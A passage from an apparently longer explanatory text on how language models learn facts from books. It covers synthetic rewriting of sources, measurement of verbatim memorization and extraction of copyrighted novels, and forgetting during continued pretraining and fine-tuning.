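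Auxiliary views alone gave the best multiple-choice scores but impaired exact recall. The difference of 1.99 between −10.00 and −11.99 means that the correct phrase was only about a seventh as probable as after training on the sources. The phrases came from the source documents, and only a third of them appeared anywhere in the auxiliary views, so a model trained on those views alone could know a fact without favouring the original words. A developer who wants the model to quote the Kelmouth history accurately should therefore keep the original in the mixture. (Whether a model can repeat whole pages is a separate question.)

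The benefit of auxiliary views grew with model size. It was small at 1 billion parameters, became noticeable at 7 billion and was larger still at 32 billion. In the largest model, auxiliary views alone again gave the best multiple-choice scores, and the combination gave the best log probabilities. The experiment may understate the effect of size because it used the same learning rate throughout, which was lower than the rates used to pretrain the two largest models.

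These gains are useful, but the 7-billion-parameter model still answered most of the factual questions incorrectly. With 322 multiple-choice inference questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the 8.8-point gain from auxiliary views alone is not overwhelming evidence by itself. It is more convincing because adding auxiliary views to paraphrases also raised both multiple-choice scores in five other models, by 1.2 to 3.3 points on factual questions and 0.3 to 5.9 points on inference questions.

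The results also depend on the comparison. Lee and colleagues had repeated the sources and paraphrases extra times to equalise the number of tokens, which could have put those texts at a disadvantage. In another experiment without the extra repetition, auxiliary views alone still came first, but adding them to paraphrases raised the factual score by only 0.3 points.

The study also helps explain why earlier research disagreed about paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li trained with 96 sequences per step and found that paraphrases helped a lot, whereas Chang and colleagues used 2,048 and found larger immediate gains from identical repetition. Lee and colleagues varied the number of sequences per step. With 64, inference scores began to collapse after about 20 exposures to repeated sources, and paraphrases delayed this until about 40. With 256, repeated sources worked nearly as well as paraphrases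 for inference, and sometimes better for facts. A larger step contains more unrelated text, which also protects against overfitting, so paraphrases help less.

### Writing out the connections

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) describes EntiGraph, an earlier method that goes further in changing how a text presents its facts. EntiGraph uses a language model to turn a small collection of documents into a much larger one. The model first lists the important people, places and ideas in a document. It then receives the document again with two or three items from the list, and writes about how those items are related. The researchers continue another model's pretraining on the resulting texts.

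For the Kelmouth history, the list might include the ferry, the harbour authority and a new road bridge. One text would discuss the ferry and the bridge, another the bridge and the harbour authority, and a third all three. The number of possible texts grows quickly with the length of the list, because n items give n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three. With 20 items, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 such groups.

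Yang and colleagues tested the method on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo expanded these 350-fold, to 455 million tokens. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the expanded text, mixing in general text to limit the loss of older knowledge. They then asked the model 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the articles without showing it the text.

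Training on EntiGraph's synthetic text raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original articles alone slightly lowered it, and training on up to 38 million tokens of paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph did. Accuracy with EntiGraph rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points, and each further point required more additional tokens than the last.

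It may seem odd that a model can learn more from rewritten text that contains no new information. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model, in which knowledge consists of links between items. Suppose the history says in one chapter that the bridge took away the ferry's passengers, and in another that the harbour authority lobbied for the bridge. Training on the book might teach the model both links without the connection between the harbour authority and the ferry's decline. EntiGraph writes that connection out. The share of all possible links that the model knows after t rounds of writing is approximately:

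accuracy(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ μ(k) · (1 − aₖ)ᵗ), summed over k

Here p is the share of links that the source states directly, and C is the further share that follows from chains of stated links. The links fall into groups, where μ(k) is the size of group k and aₖ is the chance that one round adds a given link from that group. Some links are added within a few rounds and others take many, so growth slows over a long stretch. The curve levels off at p + C because rewriting can't supply facts that don't follow from the source. The formula fits the measured scores closely, although a curve this flexible would fit many sets of results.

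Yang and colleagues also compared EntiGraph with retrieval. The original Llama model scored 60.4% when it received passages from a search, a gain of 20.9 points. EntiGraph gained 16.7 points, 80% as much, with no access to the text. Using both gave 62.6%. The search found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so most of the remaining errors came from the model's use of the text. GPT-4 scored 86.1% when it received the whole article, which suggests that a stronger model would get more out of retrieval than Llama did.

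Yang's thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), addresses the possible objection that Llama had simply absorbed GPT-4's abilities. It reports a test in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the one being trained, wrote the texts. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's texts at each amount of text, but it rose at the same rate. Lee and colleagues found that the choice of writer mattered even less. Auxiliary views from eleven setups, from small open models to much larger ones, produced factual scores between 38.5% and 40.5%, and the best score came from the writer that knew least about the documents' subjects beforehand. The two studies differ on whether a stronger writer helps at all, but both indicate that a weaker one can provide most of the benefit.

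### Adding questions and answers

Several methods from 2026 combine rewritten texts with explicit practice in answering questions. *PASTA* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) tested one on 128 Japanese entertainment news articles published after the training data of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ended. Another model wrote 200 paraphrases and 50 question-and-answer pairs for each article. Llama trained first on the paraphrases and then on the questions and answers. Finally, it answered the questions itself, and training made the reference answer more probable relative to its own.

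Before training, the model answered 2% of questions about the articles correctly. After one round of all three stages, it scored 54% on newly written questions, and its best score in seven rounds was 68%. With 500 pairs per article instead of 50, it reached 82% in the second round. Cutting the number of questions by 90% hurt performance more than cutting the paraphrases by the same proportion. Without any paraphrases, however, the model never scored above 32%.

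Each score comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points. The articles were very short, at around 500 Japanese characters or less. With 500 practice questions about such a short text, many of the "new" test questions were probably close to ones the model had practised. We should expect lower accuracy on a 90,000-word book, where 500 questions would cover only a small part. The model's average score for general conversation also fell from 4.42 to 3.81 over the seven rounds of the basic version.

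*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) also trains on questions and answers together with synthetic documents, and uses the questions to choose the documents' topics, which makes them more varied. With up to 700 million synthetic tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model became 4.4% more accurate, in relative terms, than one using retrieval (for example, about 62.6% instead of 60%). Training on enough rewritten text can therefore match or slightly beat retrieval for a fixed collection, at least with a small model. The two still work together, and *SPA* (2026), another method for small collections, presents training as a complement to retrieval.

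### Rewriting the library

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn the contents of the 1,000 books. Writing 50 new versions of each book at its original length would produce 50 × 120 million = 6 billion tokens, which is only 0.04% of a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Expanding the books 350 times, as EntiGraph did with its source texts, would produce 42 billion tokens.

A sensible set of versions might include textbook chapters, discussions of how people and events are connected, and questions with answers, along with the original and some paraphrases. The methods above worked on texts of a few thousand tokens, so the developer would probably have to rewrite each book a chapter at a time. But then a connection between chapters 3 and 20 would appear in the new texts only if the model writing them received both chapters.

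Generation could be the most expensive part. To write 50 versions of each book, the model must process it about 50 times, which also comes to 6 billion tokens of input. This input would cost $60,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million tokens. The output would add $180,000 at an illustrative price of $30 per million tokens.

A small open model would be far cheaper, and the results on weaker writers suggest it could be good enough. Reading or writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 2 × 10²⁰ operations for the whole job. Graphics processors that sustain 100 trillion operations a second and rent for $3 an hour would need about 530 processor-hours, for a total of around $1,600.

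Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, by a common rule of thumb. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that gives:

6 × 8 billion × 6 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations

Training usually makes better use of the hardware. At 400 trillion operations a second, it would take 200 processor-hours and cost about $600, compared with about $12 for one pass over the original books. The cost is proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for each token, so training a model that uses 500 billion would cost about $37,500. These estimates exclude staff time, failed runs and testing.

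Mixing in general text would raise the training cost and space out the model's exposures to each book. If the developer shuffled the 6 billion tokens evenly and trained on nothing else, a version of each book would come up about every 120 million tokens, or every 29 steps at the 4.2 million tokens per step that Chang and colleagues used. If the rewritten books made up a tenth of the mixture, the interval would be about 290 steps, nearly three times as long as in their experiment, and each gain would have more time to decay. The developer therefore has to balance teaching the model the books against protecting what it already knows.

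### Errors in the rewritten books

The writing model can also introduce mistakes. It might change 9 July to 7 July, confuse two ferry companies, or drop the word "probably" from a cautious claim. When writing about a novel, it might present a character's lie as a fact of the story. Recent books carry a particular risk, because a writing model whose training ended before July 2026 might "correct" the history by saying that the ferry still runs.

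Yang and his co-authors checked 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph texts by hand. They judged 53% to be subjective, such as interpretations of a character's motives. The source articles supported 94.4% of the rest (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%). Yang warns that the error rate could be higher for difficult material such as research papers, since the source articles were fairly simple for GPT-4.

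Even a low error rate produces many errors in a large collection. At 25 tokens per sentence, the 6 billion tokens would contain 240 million sentences. If the proportions from the hand check applied, about 6 million of them would make factual claims that the books do not support, though some of those claims might still be true.

Errors that vary from version to version do less damage than consistent ones. If one version in 50 gives the wrong date for the last ferry, the other 49 still make the right date much more probable. But if the writing model misreads a passage the same way each time, or works from a faulty outline, the mistake may appear in all 50, and the model being trained would learn it as effectively as a fact. A developer could reduce this risk by automatically checking names, numbers and dates against the original, and by using more than one writing model. Interpretations are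 harder to check, and they made up about half of the sentences in Yang's sample. A model trained on the rewritten library would learn the writing model's interpretations along with the contents of the books.

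## When a model can repeat a book word for word

A developer who trains a model on many versions of a book wants it to learn the book's content, however it is worded. Sometimes a model memorizes the exact wording and can then reproduce whole pages without the book in its prompt.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction, terms that people often use interchangeably. Memorization means that a model's weights hold a piece of training text in some form, and extraction means that the model outputs that text. Researchers can't read a book directly from the weights, so they usually infer memorization from extraction.

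The match must be long, usually at least 50 tokens (about 37 words), because a model can easily produce a short phrase like "the last ferry left" without having trained on any particular book. The prompt also must not contain the matching text. If a user quotes the first line of a novel and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot may only be copying the prompt.

### Measuring memorization

The standard test takes 100 consecutive tokens from a book. The first 50 become the prompt and the next 50 are the target. The probability that the model produces the target exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token in turn:

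p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀ = e^(−50L)

Here L is the next-token loss, averaged over the 50 target tokens. The product shrinks quickly unless the model is almost certain at every step:

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00000000000009% | about 1 quadrillion |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 99% | 61% | 1.7 |

One unfamiliar detail can make a model much less likely to repeat a passage word for word. Suppose a model gives a probability of 99% to each of 49 tokens in a 50-token passage about the Kelmouth ferry, but only one-twelfth to the remaining token, "July". The probability of the whole passage is then about 5%, compared with 61% if "July" also had a probability of 99%.

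Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this test to whole books, starting a new passage every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. They calculated p with one pass of the model over each passage, which avoids generating thousands of attempts. They let the model choose only among its 40 most probable tokens at each step, and counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie inside at least one target whose p is above a chosen threshold.

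Researchers also ran the test on books that the models should not have been able to memorize. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books. On one such book, it passed the threshold only for widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. On books from 2025, which came out after the Llama models were trained, those models passed it only for copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of these books, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, all other passages were more than a trillion times less probable than the threshold.

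### Famous books and obscure ones

Cooper and colleagues used 200 books from the Books3 collection to test 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They drew half the books at random and picked the rest by hand, including famous titles, obscure ones and works by the authors who sued Meta.

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, passed the threshold on only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. But the rate varied enormously from book to book. The table compares the first *Harry Potter* novel with *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, for whom the suit against Meta is named. All three models trained on Books3.

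| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | Coverage at p ≥ 10% | Coverage at p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

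(The figure of 42% in Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* comes from the first version of the paper.)

The 43.26% covers text that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce exactly at least half the time when given the 50 tokens before it. This alone doesn't show that the model could write out the whole novel, because the test supplies real text before every passage. So the researchers also had the model generate the book from its first few words, continuing from its own output, though they had to supply chapter headings where it tended to stop. This produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

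### Why some books and not others

Duplication is the most likely explanation. A training corpus can contain the text of a famous novel many times, in quotations, reviews and stray copies. Each repetition strengthens the model's memory of the text, which would otherwise fade, as Chang and colleagues found with facts they had invented.

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, found that they could extract more of a book from Llama 3 70B models if the book was popular. Starting from the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, they reconstructed almost the whole text. Popularity is only a stand-in for the number of copies, and Toni Morrison's *Beloved* provides more direct evidence that copies matter. The seven largest models in the study of 200 books, made by four different companies, memorized the same two regions of the novel. Both regions contain famous lines,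 and the researchers confirmed that many copies of those lines exist online.

Larger models generally memorize more. Llama 3.1 8B memorized much less of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* than Llama 3.1 70B, although both trained on the book. The pattern doesn't hold for every title. Pythia 12B has higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B at the 50% threshold, but its coverage is only a fraction of one percent, so the matches may be little more than the copyright notice.

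Models of similar size can also differ widely. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49%, compared with 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Part of that gap could reflect different training data, since neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek discloses whether it used Books3. But Llama 1 65B trained on Books3 and still memorized far less of *Harry Potter* than Llama 3.1 70B, so a book's presence in the training data can't fully explain how much of it a model memorizes. The number of copies, the number of passes and the developer's efforts to remove duplicates probably also matter.

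### Memorized text that nobody could extract

Coverage depends on the prompt as well as the model. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The 0.1% threshold was also a cautious choice, so the published figures are probably too low.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed threshold with a comparison between passages from the training data and similar passages that the model could not have trained on. A passage counts as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than would be expected from the results for the unseen passages.

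A test on Wikipedia articles shows why short matches can overstate memorization. The open model OLMo 2 32B exactly reproduced 7.54% of ten-token continuations from articles in its training data. The false-positive rate, estimated from newer articles, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictable prose. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, and the model had probably trained on that text after all.

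For books, the researchers paired each title with a later one by the same author. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the novel was realistically extractable word for word. They counted a passage as realistically extractable if it had a 95% chance of being extracted within 100,000 attempts. The least probable memorized passages had a probability of around 10⁻²¹, so extracting one at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

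The 68.5% figure depends on how well one later novel represents the author's predictable prose. But it was still 55.6% when the researchers required probabilities 100,000 times higher, so borderline cases don't account for most of it.

A developer who trained a model on the library of 1,000 new books could make a better comparison by scoring the same passages before and after training. Holding back 100 of the books from training would show how much of any rise in scores came from general familiarity with recent prose. The developer could probably extract very little of the text after a single pass over books with few copies online.

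### Recalling a name

A model may learn something from a book without being able to reproduce 50 tokens of it exactly. Jia and Nagaraj (2025) used an easier test in *Cloze Encounters*. For each of 12,916 books, they took about 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens, each containing a single name, removed the name and asked six models to fill it in. The prompt did not identify the book. For the Kelmouth history, a passage might describe the captain tying up for the last time, and the model would have to supply his surname. No model averaged more than 17% correct.

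About half the books were in Books3. Comparing the two halves directly could be misleading, because Books3 might contain a disproportionate share of popular books, which models also learn about from other sources. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year as an instrumental variable, meaning one that changes a book's chance of being in Books3 but, by assumption, does not affect the score in any other way. Nearly 14% of the collection dates from 2013 and 2014, probably because the pirate library behind it was especially active then.

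The calculation first estimates how strongly a book's year predicts its inclusion in Books3. A book from a year that supplied 7% of the collection was an estimated 46 percentage points more likely to be included than a book from a year that supplied 1%. The calculation then divides the difference in the model's scores between the two years by this difference in inclusion. If a model scored 1.3 points higher on books from the first year, the estimated effect of inclusion would be 1.3 / 0.46, or about 2.8 points.

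The estimated gain was 2.8 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.3 for GPT-4o. Because both models started from low averages, these are relative gains of 23% and 21%. Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash had relative gains of 7% to 9%, or roughly one more correct name per 100 passages. Llama 3.1 8B showed no measurable gain.

The effect was larger for less popular books. This is consistent with the results for *Harry Potter*. Reviews and fan sites already contain the names in that book, so it can have a higher score than an obscure book even if its gain is smaller.

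These effects may be overstated. Publication year can affect scores in other ways, even after Jia and Nagaraj's adjustments for popularity and ratings. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not include any books published in 2022, and low scores on those books would exaggerate the effect of Books3. Other pirate libraries may also have been most complete for the same years as Books3. The estimates are better evidence that access to full texts matters than that Books3 in particular does.

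Sag has a different objection, to the study calling name recall "performance". Earlier researchers had used the same task to detect memorization. Predicting a missing name is also very close to what pretraining optimizes, so the score is bound to depend on whether the model trained on the book. In his view, the score reveals "almost nothing" about whether a model can summarize, reason or follow instructions, and a clever choice of instrument can't fix that. He does accept that Books3 measurably affected the models' recall.

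Sag is right about the label, because the study gives no reason to think that Books3 made GPT-4o 21% better at anything other than this task. Experiments like the Norwegian one are a better guide to general ability. The result does suggest, though, that training on a book's full text leaves a model with some specific knowledge of it, even if few people discuss the book. It is unclear how much, since a model could supply the captain's surname without being able to say anything else about him.

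### Recognizing paywalled books

Recognizing a passage is even easier for a model than filling in a missing name. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested this in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* with 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. They showed OpenAI's models four versions of a paragraph, the original and three paraphrases by another model, and asked which was the original. They repeated each question with the options in all 24 possible orders.

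A capable model can often spot human writing without having trained on it, so the researchers compared books from before each model's cutoff with books from after it. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen older book gets a higher recognition rate than a randomly chosen newer one. If training made no difference, AUROC would be about 50%. For GPT-4o, it was 82% on paywalled text and 64% on free previews. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 54% on paywalled text and 64% on previews.

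This evidence suggests that GPT-4o trained on paywalled O'Reilly books, but is far from proof. Fewer than a fifth of the paragraphs used to test GPT-4o came from the newer books, so the comparison probably depends on a few titles. Language and subject matter also change over time, and a model might favour the original wording in older books because that kind of writing is more familiar.

To check for a bias from timing, the researchers tested GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff. It scored close to 50%, which they take as evidence against such a bias. But a smaller model might be worse at picking up the bias as well as worse at remembering books. The text could also have reached OpenAI by other routes, such as excerpts that users pasted into prompts. Tim O'Reilly, the publisher's founder, co-wrote the paper and has an interest in the outcome.

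### Reciting and understanding

A model that recites a page has stored the wording but may not be able to use what the page says. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, for example, could complete invented biographies but seldom answer questions about them. By contrast, when Lee and colleagues trained a model only on auxiliary views, it answered more questions correctly but was worse at exact recall.

To find out whether a model had learned from the Kelmouth history, a developer should therefore ask questions that the book does not answer explicitly, such as the traveller's question about crossing the bay. Asking the model to complete a paragraph would test whether it could recall the book's wording, and a model that failed might still give the traveller good advice.

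Famous books are poor material for such questions. If Llama 3.1 70B correctly explains why a character in *Harry Potter* lies, it may have worked out the answer from the plot or may be repeating one of the many explanations readers have posted online. A new book largely avoids this problem until people start writing about it.

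## Updating a trained model with newer texts

Developers can update a trained model by continuing its pretraining on text from after its cutoff, which is far cheaper than training a new model. The main risk is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or abilities caused by training on new data. In a recent test of six models, most improved a little on questions about recent events and lost almost none of their general ability. But most of the pages in that test came from web addresses that crawlers had visited before, and a library of 1,000 new books would not offer the same protection against forgetting.

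### Six models and sixteen months of web pages

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued pretraining six open models: OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Gemma 3 with 1 billion. The new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For the OLMo and Llama models, whose cutoff was December 2023, the researchers used crawls from March 2024 to June 2025. They started later for Gemma, which has a later cutoff. One slice of the data contained 6 billion tokens from pages with a high quality score, and the other contained 40 billion tokens selected with a lower quality threshold.

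The test, Daily Oracle, consists of true-or-false and four-option questions generated from daily news. About 25,000 of them concern events up to December 2023, and 9,700 concern later ones. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which for an answer such as "true" is:

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's "true" answers that are correct, and R is the share of the true statements that the model labels "true". Averaging over the possible answers gives a score between 0 and 1. A model that answers "true" to nearly everything gets a low score, even if its accuracy is fairly high.

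With the best settings for each model, F1 rose by an average of 0.043 for events after the cutoff and 0.027 for earlier events. Five of the six models improved on each set. For events after the cutoff, the changes ranged from +0.09 for OLMo 2 7B to −0.01 for Llama 3.2 1B. Choosing the best of several learning rates inflates these figures slightly. Retraining two of the models shifted their scores by 0.012 and 0.015.

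Only part of the 0.043 gain in F1 can come from recalling the news. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after their last crawl, so the training text could not contain the answers. F1 still rose by an average of 0.028 on these questions. Subtracting that from 0.043 leaves about 0.015 for recall, and subtracting the gain on old events leaves about the same. Neither subtraction is exact, because a model that has learned who took office in 2024 can make better guesses about 2025. Some of the gain also came from better balanced answers. On true-or-false questions about later events, Gemma's F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%.

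Training on more text added little. Of the three models compared on both slices, only OLMo 2 1B did better with 40 billion tokens than with 6 billion, and Gemma did no better after seven passes over the smaller slice than after one. In the two models checked during training, scores levelled off within the first third of training. Even a third of the smaller slice is about 17 times the size of the library.

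The learning rate mattered more. Gemma's news score peaked at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. At ten times that rate, its average on general benchmarks was still rising, but its news score had dropped slightly below the original model's. A developer who used only general benchmarks to choose the learning rate could therefore pick one that damages the model's recall of facts.

The models lost little general ability in the update. Each model's average over thirteen benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of its starting point, although both OLMo models dropped 6 or 7 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B ended with almost the same scores after three updates in a row, each on six months of text, as after one update on all the text.

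Much of the gain also survived post-training. The original and updated versions of OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B received the same fine-tuning on example conversations. The updated OLMo then averaged 53% on the news questions, compared with 48% for the original. With the better of two learning rates, the updated Llama scored 47% on multiple-choice questions about later events, compared with 38% for the original. Further training to prefer some answers over others helped OLMo and hurt Llama, both slightly, but two models are too few to explain the difference.

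### Gains and losses behind the average

An update can change many answers even when the net gain is small. The table shows the percentage of true-or-false questions that each model got right only after the update ("gained") or only before it ("lost").

| Model | Gained, old events | Lost, old events | Gained, later events | Lost, later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | 25.3 | 13.1 |
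| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 11.8 |

Models that gained more answers also tended to lose more. Over 191 comparisons with different models, learning rates and data, the best-fitting line was:

lost ≈ 0.60 · gained + 2.5 percentage points

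By this line, a model that gains 20 points would also lose about 14.5, for a net gain of about 5.5. A model that gains less than about 6 points would lose more than it gains. Öncel and colleagues conclude that learning and forgetting are one process, because the same changes to the weights produce both.

That may be right, but the table probably exaggerates the forgetting. If a model guessed at random both before and after the update, a quarter of its true-or-false answers would change from right to wrong and another quarter from wrong to right, without any change in knowledge. Every model in the table lost more answers about later events than about old ones, although it could hardly have known about the later events. Many of the lost answers must have been lucky guesses. The net figures are more reliable, because changed guesses largely cancel out.

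### Why new books might behave differently

Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in each crawl were new. Crawlers had visited the rest before, and many of those pages had probably changed little. Training on them resembles replay, the standard practice of mixing old text into the new to reduce forgetting. Öncel and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting as a property of "disjoint regimes", where the new data shares nothing with the old. They did not train a model on the new addresses alone, so the idea that the revisited pages limited forgetting remains untested.

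The library of 1,000 books is much closer to a disjoint regime. Every book is new, so there would be no replay unless the developer added it. The prose also differs from educational web pages, and training on many novels in a row may shift a model away from other kinds of writing, as perhaps happened in the Norwegian experiment. Many websites report a major news event, whereas the Kelmouth history may be the only source on the last ferry. We therefore expect the model to learn each fact less well and forget more than in the web experiment. Mixing in older general text should reduce the forgetting, and rewriting the books should help the model learn.

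A developer can also make the update reversible by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. In tests on two of the six models, training a large enough adapter taught the model about as much as full training did, and it used less memory but was no faster.

### Why old and new facts compete

Researchers first studied this competition in fine-tuning, where new facts seemed to cause hallucinations, meaning fluent but false statements. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on questions and answers. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in many attempts beforehand. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell:

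accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / all examples)

If half the examples contain facts the model doesn't know, training it until it learns all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, but only because the model has not yet learned the new facts. When all the examples contained unknown facts, the model correctly answered 95.6% of questions about the facts it knew best after a few passes through the examples, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

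Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with open models and looked for the cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training set contained only known facts.

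They considered three explanations. The model might run out of room for facts, it might pick up a habit of answering regardless of what it knows, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they made up places and taught the model which country each one belongs to. Some of the names were random codes, and others combined pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Two intermediate kinds replaced one or two pieces of a combined name with random ones. Similarity in the table measures how close the numbers that represent each name inside the model before training are to those for real cities.

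| Invented name (10,000 of each kind) | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million facts, realistic names caused a drop of 39 points, while random codes never caused a drop of more than 4. The model fully learned the new facts in every case, so neither a lack of capacity nor a general tendency to answer can easily explain the difference.

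A simplified model of memory shows how such interference could work. Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. The same training step also changes the score of "Greece" as an answer about Milan:

change in score ≈ η · a · (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

Here η is the learning rate, *a* measures how strongly the step favours "Greece", and each k is the list of numbers that represents a place. The product of the two lists is large when the places have similar representations. Enough such steps can push "Greece" above "Italy". A random code has little in common with Milan, so training on it barely changes Milan's answer.

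Training a model on the history of Kelmouth might slightly disturb its knowledge of Falmouth and Plymouth, because the names sound similar. One book would hardly matter, but 1,000 books could introduce tens of thousands of realistic names. The size of the effect is uncertain because Kaplan and colleagues trained a small model repeatedly on short questions and answers, rather than once on ordinary prose.

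Self-distillation prevented most of the damage in their experiment. The researchers kept a frozen copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and added a penalty when the new model's predictions moved away from the copy's:

total loss = next-token loss + λ · difference from the frozen copy's predictions

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without it. A penalty on changes to the model's weights did not work nearly as well. A developer who wants the model to learn a task but no new facts can instead update only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Models trained this way learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

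Fine-tuning can also encourage a model to make false statements without damaging any fact it has stored, by rewarding answers it lacks the knowledge to support. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this with 3,468 example prompts and answers. They questioned the base model about each factual claim in the answers and removed those it could not recall consistently. They then fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the edited answers and asked it for biographies of 500 people.

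The share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% with the original answers to 56.2% with the edited ones. The model also declined 252 of the requests, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to 2,000, so the method mainly made the model more cautious. For the library, this result suggests training on the books first and leaving questions about the Kelmouth ferry until the model can recall some of the answers.

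### Facts that change over time

Some new facts replace old ones. A model may have learned from years of web pages that a ferry crosses the bay at Kelmouth, and then has to learn that the service has closed. It should still give the old answer when asked about 2019, but use the latest information if the question has no date.

Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, studied how the order of training texts affects this. They invented 25,000 people and wrote 1,000 short records about each, covering 2000 to 2024. Birthdays stayed the same, but a typical person changed employer ten times. The researchers trained some models on each person's records in chronological order and others on the same records in random order.

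The models trained in random order could answer questions about any year. Those trained in chronological order did well on the latest records but forgot the earlier ones, even when every record began with its year. This happened because consecutive records of a person agreed about 99% of the time in chronological order, so a model could predict the employer without using the date. In random order, they agreed only about 20% of the time, so the model had to use the date.

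The forgetful models were easier to update, however. To correct a fact or add a new one, they needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps before the right answer became more probable than its strongest rival. Zhao and Zhu explain the number of steps with a formula that fits their results well:

steps ≈ D / (η · A · G)

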